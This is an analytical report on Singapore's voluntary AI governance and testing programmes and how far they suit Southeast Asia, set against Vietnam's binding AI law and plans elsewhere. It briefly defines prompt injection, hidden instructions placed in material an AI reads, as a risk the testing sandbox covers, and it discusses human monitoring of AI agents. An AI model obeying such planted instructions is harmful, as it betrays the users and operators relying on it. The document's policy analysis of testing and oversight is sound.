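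The participants rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications open to the public. Most needed test data made for the particular application, because a standard set of questions can't show, for example, whether a lender's chatbot gives the correct interest rates. Many also used red teaming or simulated unusual cases. These findings cast doubt on the expectation in the GenAI Framework that outside testers could start with the developers' benchmarks.

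Judging the answers was also difficult. The two most common methods were human review, which is slow, and review by another language model, which is faster but can make mistakes. The foundation recommends having people calibrate the judging model, and found that human experts mattered at every stage. It also recommends testing an application's intermediate steps, because the final answer doesn't always show where an error began.

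The pilot is good evidence that outside testing is feasible, but weaker evidence that it makes AI safer. The participants volunteered, and the organisers scheduled testing only for March and April, according to Aw's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The testing firms also had a commercial interest in showing that companies need them. Some participants wanted standards that would lead different testers to the same result on the same system, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Until such standards exist, a company can look for a more lenient tester.

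In July 2025, the pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore new tools for data and AI* (2025) reports that it also covers AI agents and risks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI system reads. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each test lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report, but it doesn't give regulatory approval.

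Companies can also test generative AI themselves. The foundation's separate tool, Project Moonshot, runs benchmarks and red teaming on language models, while the AI Verify toolkit still handles traditional AI (Ang and Akash, 2025, *FPF at PDP Week 2025*). IMDA has also written a voluntary Starter Kit for testing applications. Its consultation version covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack.

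FPF's remaining condition was that IMDA convince companies of AI Verify's value, partly by supporting newer kinds of models and protecting commercial secrets. IMDA and the foundation have made a lot of progress on supporting newer models, mostly by building new tools around the original one. Protecting secrets has become harder, because a company that wants credible outside testing has to give a tester access and, in the Sandbox, agree to publish something about the result. It is still unclear whether companies are convinced. Seventeen deployers is a respectable number for a pilot, but it is little evidence of what the thousands of companies that didn't take part think.

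Josh Lee doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the pilot or the Sandbox. In July 2025, Josh Lee shared a panel with IMDA's Lee Wan Sie, who recommended AI Verify and the Sandbox, but the remarks that Ang and Akash attribute to Josh Lee are about data protection law in Japan and South Korea. In the interview with The Peak, Josh Lee praised IMDA's guide to privacy-enhancing technologies and a national data protection standard for moving the conversation "from compliance to capability". The article doesn't mention AI Verify.

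### AI agents

In January 2026, IMDA published another voluntary framework, this one for AI agents, which can take actions such as making a payment or updating a customer database. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, lists four areas of advice for companies: limiting what an agent can do, making people accountable for it, applying technical controls throughout its life, and giving users the information and training to use it responsibly.

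If the lender used an agent to handle refunds, it might let the agent read customer accounts but require staff to approve any payment. Before launch, it would test whether the agent completes its tasks, follows company policy and uses its tools correctly, as Baker McKenzie explains. It would then introduce the agent in stages and monitor it in real time. The ministry said IMDA was also developing guidelines for testing agents.

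IMDA updated the framework in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). One addition deals with automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right. IMDA now suggests that companies monitor how often staff override an agent and how quickly they respond, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Such records are much better evidence of human oversight than a document describing it, which is what AI Verify checks for. They will show, for example, whether the lender's staff approve every refund within two seconds.

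Denise Wong, who heads the PDPC, defended the general approach at a panel in July 2026. According to Koek and Curatella, Wong said Singapore combines binding data protection law with guidance that it can revise as companies gain experience. IMDA revised the agentic framework within four months, which supports the point that guidance can change quickly. The revision doesn't show that companies follow the guidance, and the case studies in it come from organisations that volunteered them. Lee spoke at another session that week about securing the software interfaces that agents use, but Koek and Curatella report no comment from Lee on the framework.

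## Whether Singapore's approach can serve Southeast Asia, 2024 to 2026

Singapore's neighbours also have to choose between voluntary guidance on AI and binding law. Their regional bloc, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), published voluntary guidance in February 2024. In May 2025 Lee and Eunice Huang advised ASEAN governments in an article for LawTech.Asia, which Lee co-founded (Huang and Lee 2025). Lee signed the article, so it is better evidence of Lee's views than FPF's unsigned posts on AI Verify.

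An editor's note lists Huang as Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy for the Asia-Pacific. It gives no affiliation for Lee and states that both wrote in a personal capacity. Huang's job is relevant because the article favours voluntary guides, and Google helps steer the AI Verify Foundation and would have to comply with any stricter law.

### What Huang and Lee recommend

Huang and Lee think it would be "neither appropriate nor sufficient" for ASEAN governments to mimic the European Union, China or the United States. They argue that the EU's AI Act comes from fundamentally different circumstances, while ASEAN's guides take account of economic, social and cultural realities in Southeast Asia. But they don't specify which realities matter or what would go wrong if a country copied the Act, and they offer no separate argument about China or the United States. They therefore give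 little reason to reject the view that a loan applicant in Jakarta needs the same protection as one in Paris.

Huang and Lee's main recommendation is that governments use ASEAN's guides as the starting point for their own frameworks. The member states wrote the guides together, so the guides reflect a shared view of the risks and opportunities. Common foundations would also improve interoperability, meaning a company could use work done under one country's framework to meet another's. They expect this to help AI businesses grow across the region and make ASEAN more competitive.

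They also want each government to adapt the guides, because privacy law and attitudes to risk vary a lot between member states, and attitudes to risk affect how much human oversight people expect. Finally, they advise governments to study frameworks from elsewhere, including the AI Act, Japan's AI law and the OECD's recommendations, and to adopt the parts that suit them. This position is milder than its opening suggests, since they object to copying a foreign system whole, which few governments propose to do.

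Huang and Lee mention Singapore only for examples, not as a template. The examples are its Smart Nation Group, whose internal governance the 2024 guide cites, and Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's testing tool. Huang and Lee don't argue against binding AI laws either. They note that ASEAN's guides are voluntary and leave national law unchanged, so a government could follow all of the guides' advice and still pass a statute.

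### How much ASEAN took from Singapore

The regional path they recommend nevertheless looks a lot like Singapore's. In its summary of the August 2024 webinar, the National Youth Council wrote that the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (ASEAN Guide) "draws direct inspiration" from the 2020 edition of the Model Framework. The council doesn't attribute this passage to Lee, who spoke at the webinar. Allen and colleagues also see Singapore's influence in the ASEAN Guide but don't trace it in detail. Comparing the Model Framework with Huang and Lee's outline of the ASEAN Guide supports this view.

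| | Model Framework, 2020 | ASEAN Guide, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair; AI should be human-centric | AI should be transparent, explainable, fair and human-centric, as in Singapore's framework, and also secure, reliable, accountable and careful with people's data |
| First area of practice | Internal governance | Internal governance, for example an AI ethics advisory board |
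| Second area | Level of human involvement, based on the probability and severity of harm | Level of human oversight, based on a risk assessment |
| Third area | Operations management | Operations management, from collecting data to monitoring the model |
| Fourth area | Communication with the people affected | Communication with stakeholders |

ASEAN lists the same four areas of practice as Singapore, in the same order. This is better evidence of Singapore's influence than the overlap in principles, because governments and companies around the world endorse similar principles. ASEAN added advice for governments, such as training workers, investing in research and encouraging companies to use governance tools. It also proposed a regional working group and a collection of company examples, much like the compendium Singapore published in 2020.

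The resemblance is even closer for generative AI. ASEAN expanded its guidance in January 2025, about eight months after Singapore finalised the GenAI Framework. The expanded guide has nine dimensions, from accountability to AI for public good, which match Singapore's nine in the same order. The main difference is that ASEAN turns them into proposals for regional cooperation. On testing, it recommends benchmarks designed for the region, which makes sense because a chatbot that behaves well in English may not do so in Vietnamese. On accountability, it proposes activities to build consensus about who is responsible for what. Like Singapore, it does not settle who pays when, for example, a lender's chatbot quotes the wrong interest rate.

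FPF called Singapore a "price-taker", but within ASEAN it has been closer to a standard-setter. A government that starts from ASEAN's guides, as Huang and Lee advise, will start largely from Singapore's ideas, though their article doesn't mention this. But influencing voluntary guidance is a modest achievement, because it doesn't show that companies in the region follow the guidance or that it works as well outside Singapore.

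### Reasons to follow Singapore

The best argument for a voluntary approach across the region is that ASEAN's members have very different capacities. Trajano (2025), in *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance*, reported that Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos had no national AI strategy or dedicated AI agency, although Cambodia was consulting on a draft strategy. A law requiring regulators to inspect AI systems would achieve little in a country without the staff to do so. Voluntary guidance lets such countries start with what they can manage.

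ASEAN also has little alternative to voluntary guides, because it has no parliament that can pass laws for the region and its members keep full sovereignty. But this doesn't show that national governments should avoid binding laws of their own.

Allen and colleagues suggest another reason for small countries to copy Singapore. The United States, the European Union and China regulate AI differently, and a small country that imports most of its technology can avoid a clash with any of them by not passing strict rules. Many countries in the region are in a similar position, so the approach "may be compelling" for them. The argument is weaker for Indonesia, whose much larger market gives foreign companies more reason to adapt to its rules.

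Huang and Lee treat room for innovation as a major benefit of the region's approach. Trajano agrees that flexibility helps, but also argues that binding rules could attract investors by making the region look trustworthy. FPF made the opposite economic argument for Singapore's light-touch approach. Neither side gives figures, so the effect on investment is a weak argument for either position.

### What Singapore has that its neighbours may lack

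Singapore can wait to legislate because it can pass laws quickly, which other countries may not be able to do. Allen and colleagues conclude that any country borrowing Singapore's model would have to allow for its own social and institutional conditions, and they call it an "open question" whether the model works in economies of a different size.

Lee's argument that existing law already covers AI depends on how strong that law and its regulator are. Lee told the webinar audience that Singapore's PDPC can investigate a complaint about leaked personal data. Trajano wrote in September 2025 that Brunei was still finalising its data protection law and that weak infrastructure and censorship were holding back progress on AI governance in Myanmar. If a lender in one of these countries ignored the voluntary guidance, a rejected applicant might have nowhere to complain.

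But Singapore's law isn't stronger in every respect. It has no product liability statute, for example. According to Trajano, Indonesia holds the operator of an AI system liable unless someone can prove that the user was negligent, and the Philippines requires organisations to register automated processing of personal data with its privacy regulator. Whether the voluntary approach suits a country depends on whether its own laws cover the likely harms and are enforced. Huang and Lee ask governments to fit the guides to their national privacy laws, but they don't discuss what a government should do if those laws are weak.

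### The argument for binding rules

Trajano accepts that voluntary guidance suits countries still building capacity, but thinks governments should move to binding rules once they are ready. Trajano considers Singapore ready, and says its Cybersecurity Act has shown that it can regulate technology effectively. If Singapore doesn't lead, Trajano argues, it risks "setting a negative example" for the region.

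Trajano's disagreement with Huang and Lee is therefore smaller than it first appears, because all three would let countries move at different speeds. Trajano thinks countries that are able to regulate should move beyond voluntary guidance, while Huang and Lee set no end point for it. The weak part of Trajano's case is the assumption that being able to regulate is a sufficient reason to do it, since a capable government still needs to know which harms its current laws miss.

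Voluntary guidance is a poor substitute for law against deepfakes, including those used in elections. Lee, who put deepfakes among the biggest threats from generative AI, observed that political campaigns in the region already use the technology. A voluntary guide written for companies will not deter someone who fakes a candidate's speech. According to Trajano, the Philippines responded to deepfakes with an election resolution that requires disclosure of AI use. Singapore has itself legislated against some kinds of AI-generated sexual material.

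Harjani has a related worry that deliberate attacks get too little attention, since much of the debate on AI governance concerns accidental harm, such as bias in a model's training data. An attacker might fool a self-driving car or a face-recognition lock, and such attacks are hard to detect. The criticism has some force because AI Verify's first version had no security checks, although Singapore has since added them. Harjani suggests extending some existing cybersecurity rules to AI and doesn't call for a general AI law. Extending existing rules would be easier for Singapore than for a country with few of them.

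### Vietnam's binding law

The obvious reply to these objections is that a country can have both voluntary testing and binding law, and Vietnam is now an example. Its National Assembly adopted an AI law on 10 December 2025, three months after Trajano wrote that no ASEAN member had one. The law took effect on 1 March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Vietnam's AI law now in force*. Le (2026), in *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*, describes it as the first comprehensive AI law to take effect in Southeast Asia.

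The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) reported in July that the government had named 46 high-risk systems. Thirty-one are in transport. Only two are in healthcare, and both involve surgical robots, so a tool that ranks emergency patients isn't among them. One of the two banking systems makes lending decisions independently.

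If the lender from the earlier examples built such a system for use in Vietnam, it would have to classify the system and report the result to the Ministry of Science and Technology before using it, according to the government's translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The system would also need a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An approved outside body must assess some high-risk systems, but the lender can assess the others itself or hire an assessor.

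Vietnam has kept self-assessment, which was the main reason to doubt AI Verify's results, but a lender that cheats risks more. Regulators periodically inspect high-risk systems and can suspend one if they find that its declaration was dishonest. Under the law, the state must also promote voluntary compliance. A lender could use AI Verify to look for gaps in approval rates and organise its records before the assessment. But a completed AI Verify report wouldn't prove that the lender had complied, because AI Verify has no pass mark.

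The word "independently" may also matter a great deal. Vietnam's list includes a model that approves loans by itself, which Singapore's matrix calls "human-out-of-the-loop", but may not include one that only makes recommendations to staff. Singapore treats the choice between the two as a matter of good practice, whereas in Vietnam it could determine whether the strictest rules apply. A lender there would then have an incentive to have staff approve the model's recommendations without really checking them.

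Vietnam's AI law partly supports Huang and Lee's argument. According to Le, it draws on the EU's AI Act, while an official compared its safety level with South Korea's law and its promotion of development with Japan's. Huang and Lee recommended this kind of selective borrowing. But Vietnam took its risk-based structure from the EU's Act, which they considered a product of different circumstances, and made that structure binding. Vietnam's example also shows that a country in the region doesn't need Singapore's wealth to pass such a law.

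Vietnam's AI law lets existing high-risk systems keep running until March 2027, or September 2027 in education, healthcare and banking, unless regulators find a substantial risk of harm. It is too early to tell whether the law protects people better than voluntary guidance does. Binding rules can also be misused. Vietnam bans the use of AI to create false content that could seriously harm national security or public order, and the effect of that ban depends heavily on who decides what is false.

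### Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia

Malaysia, which has had voluntary national guidelines, may be next, as its government now plans an AI Governance Bill. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described the bill as a "preventive layer" on top of existing laws (The Star, *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind*, 2026). This addresses a weakness of relying on existing law, which mostly helps people after harm has happened. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reported in October that the government expects to introduce the bill in early 2027, with stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight for high-risk systems.

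The bill would also create a system for reporting AI incidents so that the government can spot patterns and improve its safeguards, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). One concern is children who become emotionally dependent on chatbots. Malaysia is also setting up an AI safety institute to develop tests and standards. If parliament passes the bill, Malaysia will have followed roughly the path Trajano recommends, from voluntary guidelines to binding rules accompanied by testing.

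The direction is less clear elsewhere. In September 2025 Thailand was reviewing a decree modelled partly on the EU's AI Act, with registration for high-risk systems and penalties, according to Trajano. It was also drafting a separate law to promote AI innovation. Indonesia has been working on a presidential regulation, but Natasya Amalia, a lawyer in Jakarta, found no confirmed date for it. These moves towards binding law make it harder to describe voluntary guidance as the Southeast Asian approach, though two countries don't make a regional consensus.

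### Singapore's plans as ASEAN chair

Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Josephine Teo promised to align the region's approaches to AI governance and make it easier to move data across borders. Singapore would also invest more in shared language models, governance toolkits and training, with particular attention to small companies. Teo warned that burdensome data rules make it harder for these companies to expand.

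Shared toolkits and training would help with unequal capacity, provided that countries also get the staff to use them. But they are not the leadership on binding rules that Trajano wanted. When Prime Minister Lawrence Wong accepted the ASEAN chairmanship in November, the priorities were a more integrated market and wider partnerships, with AI as an opportunity for members to pursue together, according to AsiaOne's *Deeper integration, wider partnerships as Singapore takes ASEAN helm in 2027* (2026). By then, ASEAN had signed its Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which aims to set common rules for digital trade.

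Vietnam's law makes alignment harder than it was when Huang and Lee wrote. Two voluntary frameworks can share a crosswalk, as Singapore's and America's do, and an inexact match has few consequences. But a small lender operating in both Singapore and Vietnam needs to know whether a test it ran in one country will count towards its legal duties in the other. ASEAN's guides can give the two governments a common vocabulary to discuss this, though Vietnamese regulators would still have to agree to accept the test result.
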